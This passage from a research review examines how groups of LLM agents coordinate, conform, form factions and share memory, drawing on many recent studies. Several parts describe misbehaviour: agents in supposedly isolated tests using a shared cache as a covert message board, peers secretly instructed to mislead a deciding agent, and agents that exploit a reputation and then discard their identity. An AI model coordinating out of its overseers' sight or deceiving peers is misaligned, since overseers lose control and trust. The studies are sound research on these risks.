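The reason seems to be that the Reviewer often withheld approval, so its team submitted fewer answers and learned less about its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced a submission in every cycle, the recovery rate on 400 problems rose from 19.8% to 61.3% with the model they tested, and they could no longer detect a difference from the teams without roles. They describe this part of the study as exploratory and note that a cautious Reviewer can be valuable when each evaluation is expensive. In payroll, for example, testing an answer by submitting it could mean underpaying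 people.

Software that strictly enforced the roles did not solve the problem either. It gave the Planner no way to state an answer and rejected output in the wrong format. Recovery improved, significantly for one of the three models. But overall accuracy did not rise, because between 8% and 17% of runs used up their retries without finishing.

A role therefore affects both what an agent does and what it can stop the others from doing. The second effect may matter more for collective agency, because a collective agent has to respond to changed circumstances, and one member with a veto over submissions can keep the group from learning about them.

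Developers can also let agents choose their own roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several arrangements on business and technical tasks. In one, a coordinator assigned roles and the other agents worked in parallel. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or decided not to take part. In tests with 16 instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second arrangement scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the coordinator arrangement's 0.767, as judged by another language model.

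The agents that took turns had the advantage of building on finished work as well as choosing their roles. A third arrangement supports this explanation. Agents saw a record of roles from earlier tasks but chose their own simultaneously, and in a pilot study they scored 0.503, against 0.724 for agents that took turns. They often duplicated roles because they couldn't see what the others were choosing. So autonomy helped only when the agents had current information about the group.

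The effect of free choice also depended on the model. In a separate comparison with eight agents, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. Yet GLM-5 did better taking turns than under a coordinator, so whether a model needs fixed roles seems to depend on the arrangement as well as on the model's ability.

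Eight of Dochkina's agents divided the work without stable roles, inventing 5,006 different roles over many tasks. Stable roles can also emerge without central assignment. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents developed a lasting division of labour on their own. An index of how fixed this division was levelled off at 0.972 when the agents' skills were symmetric and at 0.985 when they were complementary. A developer who wants division of labour may not need to assign permanent roles, although permanent roles could still help the agents learn whom to ask.

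### Names and reputations

An agent with a lasting name can acquire a reputation if the others remember what it did. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 50 consecutive games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents described one another after each game. They called Charlie "subtle" 38 times, which the paper treats as a consistent reputation, but they also called Diana subtle 35 times, so the word did not distinguish Charlie very well.

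Giving agents reputations does not necessarily make them cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation when each agent has an incentive to act selfishly. Information about a partner's past behaviour sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. People seem to respond more predictably to being identifiable. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), anonymity reduced cooperation in human groups that had to share the work of cleaning up.

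For reputation to work, agents also need names they can't easily discard. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) presents an economic model of agents that can exploit a good reputation, abandon the identity attached to it, and start again under a new one. If a new identity is easy enough to get, the threat of losing a reputation may not keep an agent honest. This is mainly a problem in open markets, where nobody controls who joins. A company can prevent it by assigning its own agents' names.

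Even a reliable reputation belongs to an individual agent. If Agent 7 trusts Agent 4 because of Agent 4's record, the two may work together closely, but Agent 7 need not give weight to the team's interests. It might favor a helpful outsider over an unhelpful teammate.

### Team labels

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports an unusually large experiment on whether agents favour their own group over outsiders. Chen divided agents, usually eight at a time, into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between one member of its own group and one member of another. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate choices, with or without the labels and the record of past rounds. She measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

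Earlier studies found that a label alone produced strong favouritism, but the agents in those studies gave up nothing by being generous. For example, the agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) divide points between two others and can't keep any themselves. Chen repeated her experiment with an option to keep points. With GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone produced 6.23 points of favouritism when agents couldn't keep points and 1.84 when they could. Ten rounds of history added almost nothing in the first version and 3.77 points in the second.

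Chen then replaced the real history with invented histories. On all fifteen OpenAI models she tested, favouritism was small when the agents had seen everyone share equally, and it reversed when they had seen their own group favour the other group. She concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had seen and had no fixed loyalty to their group.

The newest models fit this account fairly well. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds of play, but showed 5.6 points of favouritism after an invented history in which each group favoured itself. It had seemed impartial partly because it always began by sharing equally and so never encountered favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

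Individual identity could override group identity. Chen gave some agents a history in which the groups favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and one outsider had been generous. When she hid the labels, eleven of the fifteen models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. When she also renamed the candidates so that the agents could not recognise them, favouritism almost disappeared in fourteen models. Stable names can therefore hinder a group's identity by letting agents judge one another individually. The exact figures depend on the wording of the prompt, and one rewording removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

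Labels can also divide a team that is supposed to cooperate, as Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues found in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They formed groups of nine to 25 agents running on models from three to five families. In one game, at least three-quarters of the group had to vote for the same leader. In another, the agents had to agree repeatedly on which agent to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. No agent gained individually from supporting another agent of the same model family.

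The researchers looked for clusters of agents that followed one another's votes, then scored how closely the clusters matched the model families. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. When the agents could not see which family the others belonged to, scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.08. When they could, scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leadership game and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game. On average across tasks, success fell from 96% to 81%, and groups used 55% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

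The agents responded to the labels, not to any real similarity between their models. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the family names, factions formed along the false names, and arbitrary colours produced factions too. Similar splits appeared when groups had to choose a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count for everyone, so the effect was not confined to games without a correct answer.

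This result is compatible with Chen's finding that a label alone has little effect when agents must give something up to be generous. In these games, an individual agent gave up nothing by supporting a teammate with the same label, even though doing so harmed the group. The agents also interacted for many rounds, so an early preference for the same label could become a pattern that others copied.

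The labels may have helped the agents coordinate within subgroups rather than as a whole group. Suppose four agents labelled "teal" all support a teal candidate while three labelled "coral" support a coral one. Each faction agrees on a candidate, but the group of nine still has no leader. Labels can thus unify part of a system while making the whole less like a single agent.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents while keeping them available to the software that assigns the work. Agents can keep their individual names. Agents in the unlabelled groups could still identify one another well enough to vote and send messages, and they did not form factions.

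Both experiments used labels that divided the agents, so neither tested a label shared by everyone, such as "Payroll Team" for all ten payroll agents. Chen's results suggest that such a label would matter less than how the agents had seen the team behave. In another part of her study, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. On fourteen of the fifteen models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's stated attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the stolen points did. But most of the victims still gave the two offenders almost nothing.

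## Experiments on identical and mixed models

Copies of one model might coordinate easily because they reason alike. If two copies working on payroll have to give a new file the same name without communicating, each can pick the name that seems most natural, and the names will probably match. But reasoning alike makes it harder for agents to do different things. If ten copies each start on whichever bug looks most urgent, all ten may choose the same one. Even if each picked one of ten bugs at random, they would cover only six or seven on average, and would cover all ten about once in 2,750 attempts.

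Most experiments test only whether copies of the same model can agree. Riedl's guessing game required agents to act differently from one another, but each of his groups ran on a single model, so his results don't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

### Fifty agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) studied whether copies of a model would agree on one of two options when they had no reason to prefer either. Their paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, first circulated in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

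In each group, half the agents began with the letter "k" and half with "z". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked it to choose which letter to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt offered no reward and did not mention agreement. The researchers also kept swapping the two letters at random, so that a model's slight bias toward one letter could not produce a consensus.

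Groups of 50 copies of either Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs by the time each agent had chosen about ten times. Groups of either Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never became unanimous.

One equation described the behaviour of nine of the ten models:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the first option's lead: the number of agents supporting it minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. *P*(*m*) is the probability that the next agent chooses the first option, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The only parameter that differs between models is *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. An agent with a *β* of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large *β* always joins the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception to this pattern, as it sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists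 use the same equation for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another.

If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is 0.2. When *β* is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing that option. This is less than the 60% who already support it, so the lead tends to shrink. When *β* is 3, the chance is 77%, and the lead tends to grow. The change from shrinking to growing happens at *β* = 1.

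Unanimity requires a stronger majority force than this. Even when everyone agrees, the next agent dissents with a probability of roughly *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents will have about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. This number drops below one when *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

| Majority force (*β*) | Chance that the next agent joins a 60% majority | What happens in a group of 50 |
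|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | The lead disappears and the group stays divided |
| 1.5 | 65% | About 93% settle on one option, but a few agents usually dissent |
| 3 | 77% | The group becomes unanimous |

For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, while the force needed for unanimity increased. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the two would cross at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that point at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. When they let divided groups split up, 150 copies of Llama 3 70B broke into smaller groups that held together, including one of 25.

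Developers have since replaced all of these models. The more capable ones generally stayed unanimous in larger groups, so current models may well have higher limits, but the old figures can't show how much higher.

The experiment is good evidence that copies can influence one another, but it provides little evidence about collective agency because the group had no goal. De Marzo says that following the majority is an ingredient of coordination but involves no division of labour or reasoning about what others intend.

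### Conventions that no agent preferred

Agents in a real system rarely see what everyone else is doing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a "naming game", in which agents meet only in pairs and each picks a letter. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five meetings but does not know it belongs to a larger group.

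Groups of 24 copies of the same model, choosing from ten letters, settled on a single letter for all four models tested. This took at most about 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of 200 also reached consensus. So a group can form a shared convention even when each member's only goal is to match its current partner.

The conventions were biased even when the agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third. This happened because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent without a history would not have revealed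 this bias, because it appeared in response to histories that agents acquired by meeting each other. The group then reinforced it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". They tested Llama 3.1 again and added GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a Qwen model. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

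Interaction could strengthen a preference that individual agents already had, create one when the agents began neutral, or reverse one. In one reversal, individual copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Groups of different models could also reach opposite results from nearly identical starting points. Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

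Group size mattered because chance affects small groups more. If three agents happen to match on one word a few times, they may settle on it permanently. In a large group, these coincidences mostly cancel out, and the model's underlying tendency determines the result. When groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

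De Marzo found that large groups have trouble agreeing, but those agents had no memory and saw everyone's choices, while the naming-game agents remembered a few partners and saw nobody else. A few large groups in the naming game also failed to agree. Large groups of Llama agents never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", although *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that limiting who meets whom can restore consensus in such cases.

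A company that tested one payroll agent, or even three, could therefore be wrong about what a hundred would do. However, a group that reverses its members' preference may not have acquired a goal. Flint and colleagues' simulations reproduced the reversal from only each agent's reactions to its recent history.

### One agent that never gives in

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held their conventions by adding "committed" agents that always used the other letter after a group had settled on one. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. It took more committed agents to overturn the letter that the model favoured. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

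These results allow a rough version of the causal test for a collective agent. Suppose a single agent controlled all the uncommitted players and wanted as many points as possible. Once it noticed a player that would never change letters, it would move everyone else to that player's letter, because then every pair would match. It would do this for one committed player or for ten, whichever letter they used.

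The real groups behaved differently. Some resisted switching letters until committed agents were a majority, and the same group could give up one letter easily but hold on to the other. "A group trying to score points" therefore describes them poorly. If the supposed goal also included a preference for particular letters, the description would mostly restate the model's own quirks.

### Following peers who are wrong

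In the naming game, it makes sense for agents to adopt each other's choices. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also follow others on questions with a correct answer, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent made the final decision after reading answers and reasons from five peers. They secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools.

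In the first experiment, all six agents ran on the same model. Most models remained fairly accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three, a majority of the peers. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Because the researchers controlled how many peers were wrong, the decline shows that the peers influenced the decision.

The agents may have treated their peers' agreement as evidence rather than submitted to social pressure. A sensible person might well trust five usually reliable colleagues who independently gave the same answer with plausible reasons. The deciding agent's mistake was partly to treat its peers as independent when someone had given them all the same instruction. Copies of one model raise a similar problem even without deception, because they may agree by making the same mistake.

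*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two related studies by De Marzo's group. One adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. The models were always right on their own, but began to give wrong answers when they read that a group had done so. They conformed more to a group described as scientists or judges than to one described as children or chatbots.

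The other study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. According to Dolan, the researchers separated each agent's tendency to follow the majority from its own leaning on the question. Groups of 50 agents could hold a position for a long time even though their members would have rejected it individually. A few stubborn agents could also move a group to such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed them. This is a form of hysteresis, like the coordination that outlasted small patches in Doulcier's model of cells. It gives the group some persistence of its own, since the group's position depends on its history as well as its current members.

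### Why copies make poor second opinions

Suppose three agents vote on whether payslips are correct, and each is right 80% of the time. The vote helps less the more often they are wrong together. The table assumes that all three make the same judgement on some payslips, right or wrong, and err independently on the rest.

| Correlation between the agents' errors | Majority is right | All three agree |
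|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 89.6% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 76% |
| 1 (always the same) | 80% | 100% |

As the agents' errors become more correlated, the agents agree more often and the vote becomes less useful, even without any communication between them. Judging a team by how often its agents agree would favor the last row, where the second and third agents add nothing.

Using different models should reduce the correlation between the agents' errors, although perhaps not to zero, since developers train their models on similar material. But accuracy also matters. If one agent is right 80% of the time and the other two only 60%, a majority vote is right 74% of the time even when their errors are independent, so the company would do better to rely on the best agent alone.

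*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared groups of three copies of one model with groups of three that mixed models from different families. The agents first made their own estimates and then discussed them to reach a consensus. Discussion between copies was no more accurate than pooling their separate estimates. Even so, groups made up only of Gemini, the best single model, were more accurate than the mixed groups by 0.88 standard deviations, a large difference. Gemini's ability seems to have contributed more to accuracy than the variety the other models brought.

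The result is a reason not to treat accuracy as a sign of unity, because three copies of Gemini could produce the best answers while gaining nothing from being a group.

### Mixed groups and their strongest members

A mixed group makes it easier to see who influences whom, because its members can start with different habits. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports a version of the naming game in which each group contained a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. The Claude groups, for example, used Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave each model its own label and filled its copies' memories with it, so each group began divided by model.

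In the example trials, one for each of seven model families, the whole group ended up using the large model's label. Agents running on the other two models must have changed their choices because of what they encountered in the game, since similarity alone would have left each model with its own label. But seven chosen examples can't establish how often groups settle on the large model's label, and models from one family are more alike than models from competing companies.

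*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares every possible mix of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in groups of seven agents that could all see one another's answers. Mixed groups took longer to agree than uniform ones. Groups with a GPT-4o majority were consistently more accurate, so the final answer depended mainly on which model was more common. In a separate setup with a central agent, accuracy depended mostly on that agent's model, even when another agent in the group used a stronger one.

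Agents may be more persuasive to each other when their models are similar. In another part of their study, Ko and colleagues changed the model behind three misleading peers. More capable peers generally lowered an agent's accuracy more. But on several tasks, an agent running on a Qwen model lost more accuracy with peers running on Qwen2.5 14B than with peers running on GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more convincing when they come from a model of the same family, but Qwen2.5 14B may simply have been better at arguing for a wrong answer on those tasks. Showing the same arguments to deciding agents from several families would help distinguish these explanations.

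Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of people and AI agents in which random pairs developed shared descriptions over repeated rounds. Groups with few AI agents converged on the humans' descriptions, which often compared things to familiar objects. Groups with many AI agents converged on the agents' more abstract and geometric descriptions. Intermediate proportions disrupted agreement. Two language models are probably much more alike than a language model and a person, but the result suggests that a team with a clear majority of one kind may agree more easily than an evenly divided one.

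### Separating likeness from influence

Since copies of a model can agree without affecting each other, a fair comparison of uniform and mixed groups has to include agents that cannot communicate. Suppose copies of one model give the same answer 90% of the time without communicating and 95% of the time after discussion, while agents running on different models go from 50% to 85%. A researcher who measured only the final answers would probably call the copies more unified, even though discussion changed the mixed group's agreement much more.

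The experiments differ in how well they separate the two.

| Study | Can it separate likeness from influence? |
|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Yes. Swapping the letters removed the shared preference, and the agents' choices changed with the list they saw |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Yes. The researchers changed some agents and observed the rest |
| Flint and colleagues | Largely. They compared agents without a history to groups of different sizes |
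| Ko and colleagues | Yes. They changed the number of misleading peers |
| *Who Is the Influencer?* | Yes. Each model started with a different label |
| *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* | Partly. It compares accuracy before and after discussion, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change |
| *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* | Not from speed alone. Copies may agree sooner because they start closer together |

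*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) shows why it is useful to also test agents without communication. Agents running on the same model chose between red and blue, with or without messages between neighbours. Llama 8B had a clear bias towards red, so red agents made up the vast majority of its largest groups. Anyone who saw only those groups might have concluded that the agents had persuaded one another. For most of the open models in the study, messages between neighbours made agreement harder, so connecting copies can disturb an agreement that they would have reached separately.

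### Does mixing models lower unity?

Copies of the same model tend to give the same answer for the same reasons, and mixing models removes this source of agreement. Results from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o groups suggest that mixing also slows agreement that arises in other ways. Slower agreement does not necessarily mean weaker integration, because agents that start far apart have to respond to one another more before they can agree, while copies that start with the same answer may not need to respond at all.

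Mixed groups can still influence their members and reach a consensus. Besides the naming game with three models, the best evidence is Del Giudice's experiment, in which mixed groups formed factions only when the agents could see model labels, whether true or false. The difference between the models was therefore not enough by itself to divide them.

Mixing models could still lower unity in some cases, for two reasons. If Ko and colleagues are right that models are more easily swayed by models from their own family, the connections between unlike agents will be weaker. Agents that can't communicate may also need to anticipate one another, as in Jørgensen's example of two agents with a shared payoff. A copy has an advantage there because it can predict the other's choice by working out its own. Mixing models could matter a great deal for a team with few communication channels and very little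 for one that communicates constantly.

The experiments give stronger evidence that mixing models lowers agreement than that it lowers integration. They mostly measured whether groups agreed or answered correctly, so the effect of mixing on collective agency remains an open question. A better test would give uniform and mixed teams the same goal, then change the circumstances and see whether each team adjusted as a single agent with that goal would. At least some of the tasks should require members to do different things, since copies of one model are likely to have the most trouble with those. The mixed team would also need a reason to stay together, as unlike partners do in egalitarian transitions in biology. A shared score for the whole task could provide one.

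Such a test should also check whether one model is leading the rest. If nine small models on the payroll team always end up following a tenth, stronger one, the team may look highly unified even though one member provides most of its direction. Replacing the stronger model could then change what the whole team does, but replacing any of the others would change little.

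## Experiments on shared memory, replacement of members and limited channels

The effects of shared memory, member replacement and limited channels are hard to study separately, because agents that lose one source of information can use another. If the payroll company replaces Agent 4, its replacement can catch up by reading the project log. If the company blocks messages between the agents, they can leave notes for one another in the log, and without a log they can still see one another's changes to the software. An experiment that removes only one source may find little effect even though the agents depend heavily on one another.

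### Coordination without messages

Stigmergy is coordination through traces, such as the scent trails of ants, and it doesn't require agents to exchange messages or meet. *On the Implicit and on the Artificial* gives the example of a model of wasp nest building, in which each simulated wasp deposits a brick when it comes across certain arrangements of bricks. The new brick changes the arrangement, which may prompt the next wasp to add another. No wasp needs a plan of the nest. Engineers at Harvard's engineering school have built simple robots that use the same principle to excavate and build.

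Stigmergy can also solve problems that no individual has considered. Suppose ants can reach some food by a 10-metre route or a 20-metre route, and half of them start on each:

1. Every ant leaves a scent as it walks.
2. Ants on the short route finish twice as many trips in the same time, so the scent there builds up faster.
3. Other ants tend to follow the stronger scent, and add to it.
4. The scent on the long route evaporates faster than the few remaining ants renew it.

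The colony ends up on the shorter route, although no ant has compared the two. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes an improved version of this method, in which a simulated ant can leave more scent on a better route.

The same mechanism can divide work. In an example from *Swarms on Continuous Data*, an insect cleans the nest, and its nestmates find it clean and do something else. The colony avoids duplicated work without anyone assigning the job.

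Natural traces of this kind are usually local, meaning that only an insect that visits the place can detect them. A change to one software file is local in the same way, because only agents that open the file will see it, whereas a project log that all ten payroll agents read is not. Local traces can therefore coordinate the agents working on the tax tables without affecting those working on the payslips.

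Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, write that collective intelligence cannot arise without a communication mechanism. That is plausible if scent trails and changed files count as mechanisms, but not if only messages do. Messages and memory also overlap in practice. Of the nine open-source protocols (sets of rules for exchanging messages) they examined, all those that connect agents to other agents also keep track of the state of a session.

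### Two hundred agents in one world

The largest experiment on these questions is SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in August 2026. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, they placed 200 agents on a map of 72 by 54 squares that contained chitin, cellulose, fungi, minerals and seaweed, along with facilities for processing them. Droughts, storms and pollution struck periodically. No agent had an assigned role, and all had the same long-term task of helping the environment withstand these shocks better by finding materials, running experiments, building devices and writing programs to control them.

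According to *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by the technology research institute Envisioning, the agents could take only fixed types of action, and a deterministic simulator computed whether their inventions worked. Persuading other agents that a bad machine was good therefore could not make it succeed.

The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Agents can message, teach and trade | Agents can copy one another's programs | Agents share a world |
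|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Separate worlds | No | No | No |

In the full culture condition, agents could also publish notes and edit the programs on one another's devices. In the condition without explicit culture, the researchers also hid who had made each device and which earlier version it came from. Agents could notice only physical changes, such as a resource running low or a new machine appearing. In the last condition, 100 agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

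A machine in SwarmWorld stays where its maker left it and keeps running its program, so it can work like the wasps' bricks. Soha describes one agent that built a chitin device set to switch on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent found the device, copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50, and installed the new version on its own device to compare the two. The second agent did this without any conversation with the first. According to Envisioning, most reuse of technology began with an agent observing a machine.

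Blocking messages was far from enough to make the agents independent, because even in the condition without explicit culture they could affect one another through the materials they shared. If one agent uses the last chitin in an area, the others there have to build with something else.

The agents also divided the work. Some travelled widely to explore and test, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and repair them. Over shorter periods, individual agents moved between these roles as needs changed. Envisioning adds that these role changes were linked to how mature the world's technology was.

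Identical agents can become different in this way because they start to read different things. An agent beside a broken machine learns about the fault and may repair it, while an agent with no machine nearby has more reason to explore. The division of labour could then sustain itself, as in the clean nest, since the other agents no longer need to attend to a machine that one has repaired.

A division of labour is good evidence that the agents were not just an aggregate, but cities have one too, and few people would describe a city as pursuing a single goal. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), the researchers describe the mature society as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". It consisted of lasting neighbourhoods, each built around certain technologies, with a few local hubs and some agents that linked neighbourhoods. If anything in SwarmWorld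 was becoming a single unit, it may have been a neighbourhood rather than the whole population.

### The village after its builders had left

The researchers then permanently removed all the agents, so none could make repairs, and subjected the agents' machines to a series of droughts, storms and bouts of pollution. The score measured how much service all the machines in a world maintained during these disasters.

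Soha reports an average score of 0.0446 for the shared world without explicit culture and 0.0356 for the best of the separate worlds. The shared world scored about 25% higher, even though the comparison used the separate worlds' best results. Soha does not report how much the scores varied between runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The agents in this shared world could not copy programs, so inherited code can't explain their advantage. Their machines may have complemented one another, with one handling droughts and another storms. A simpler possibility is that more agents had worked on the same village.

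*Towards a Science of Collective AI* proposes a measure that would help to separate these explanations. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* defines the collaboration gain as

Γ = performance of the group ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same total resources

A Γ above 1 means that working together added something that extra resources alone would not have. Dividing the two SwarmWorld scores gives 1.25, but that is Γ only if a single agent had as many resources as the entire society. A hundred agents that each start from nothing are a weaker comparison than one agent that works a hundred times as long, because that agent could keep building on its own earlier machines.

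The researchers call their result a "bounded form of swarm advantage" because interaction in a shared world was most valuable for building and maintaining a whole set of technologies. Separate agents remained competitive at finding the single best device. This makes sense, because independent attempts give more chances of an unusual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an exceptional device, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

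The withdrawal test is a demanding test of what the agents had made, but a poor test of whether they had become a collective agent, because no agents were left when scoring started. What agents make can keep working without them, as a flood wall does after its builders die. The SwarmWorld machines did more than a wall, since their programs responded to conditions such as humidity. But with no agents left to revise the programs, the machines' policies were fixed, like a thermostat's, so Jørgensen's result about fixed policies counts against treating the machines as an agent.

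Intervening while the agents were still present would be more informative. For example, the researchers could have destroyed all the drought machines in one neighbourhood and watched whether agents elsewhere changed what they were building. A single agent trying to protect the whole map would have moved some of its effort to the damaged neighbourhood, while separate groups that each looked after only their own neighbourhood might not have reacted.

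### Shared notes and private notes

A shared store gives each agent both a place to keep its own notes and access to other agents' notes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) separates these two effects by comparing three conditions. In the first, the agents have a shared store. In the second, each agent has a private store, and everything else is the same. In the third, the researchers remove the store, the part of the prompt that describes it and the three operations for using it, but leave the tasks unchanged.

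| Comparison | What a difference between them would show |
|---|---|
| No store and private store | The effect of having notes at all |
| Private store and shared store | The effect of reading and changing other agents' notes |

Without the private store, a researcher could easily mistake the benefits of better note-taking for those of teamwork. An agent that records which approaches have failed will repeat fewer mistakes even if no other agent reads the record.

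The study reports that agents can coordinate through a shared store even when nobody has told them to collaborate or that the store is shared. This could begin when one agent saves a note for its own use. Another agent finds the note, sees that it did not write it, and infers that somebody else is using the store. It may then write something for the other agent to find. The paper notes that developers often run many agents with shared caches and temporary folders that nobody thinks of as channels. In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI tests used a shared cache of this kind as a message board.

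This result is a strong warning for anyone who tries to keep agents apart, but unprompted coordination does not require a common goal. Ten agents working on separate tasks may all benefit from a shared list of things that do not work, with each using the list for its own purposes. An experimenter could test for a common goal by giving one agent the chance to help the group in a way that would make its own result worse.

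Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, went further and removed almost everything except the shared store. Each group had three agents with simple tools and very short instructions. The agents kept no context between turns, but they could send messages and edit a shared text store. The store decayed, so text did not last by itself. The agents still cooperated, developed ways of managing the storage, and produced complex texts that changed over time.

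Because notes in this experiment decay, a text is unlikely to last long unless agents keep renewing it, as ants renew a scent trail. If each note has a 20% chance of disappearing in every round, a note that nobody maintains has only an 11% chance of lasting ten rounds and almost no chance of lasting a hundred.

Because the agents forgot everything between turns, each turn effectively replaced every member. Whatever continued had to be in the store, the messages or the model itself. The model is a possible source because three copies of it might invent the same way of organising an untidy store every time. An experimenter could test this by erasing the store halfway through. If the same system of organisation came back, it would have come from the model rather than the group's history. A different system would mean that the store had held something specific to that group.

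Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents in the AI Village project that leave lessons, handover notes and even poems for later versions of themselves. They are trying to make up for what they lose when software compresses their long histories into short summaries. According to Asterisk, producing more records does not solve this problem, because a thousand notes also have to be compressed before a later agent can use them.

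### Habits that pass to new agents

Replacing agents one after another shows whether a group's way of working depends on particular members. TerraLingua is a simulated world whose agents have limited lifespans and scarce resources but can leave written artefacts behind. The agents developed norms of cooperation, divided labour and made attempts at government. They also revised earlier artefacts into branching families. Asterisk emphasises that the artefacts mattered only when later agents reused them. Without reuse, stored artefacts preserve a population's history but do not give its behaviour continuity.

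A habit can last across generations of agents without passing from one agent to the next. If every instance of a model prefers to write dates with the year first, the tenth generation of payroll agents will do so even if it has read nothing by the first nine. Experiments can control for this by comparing later generations with new agents that have no predecessors, since only a difference between the two groups could be due to inheritance.

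*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) finds that, outside the laboratory, copying explains almost all of the conventions that agents came to share. The agents copied in proportion to what they had seen, but each option also had a "floor" set by what the model writes by default. Where the model already had a strong habit, as with capital letters, no amount of copying could move the population away from it. Newly coined names had floors close to zero, so they were the easiest to plant and spread.

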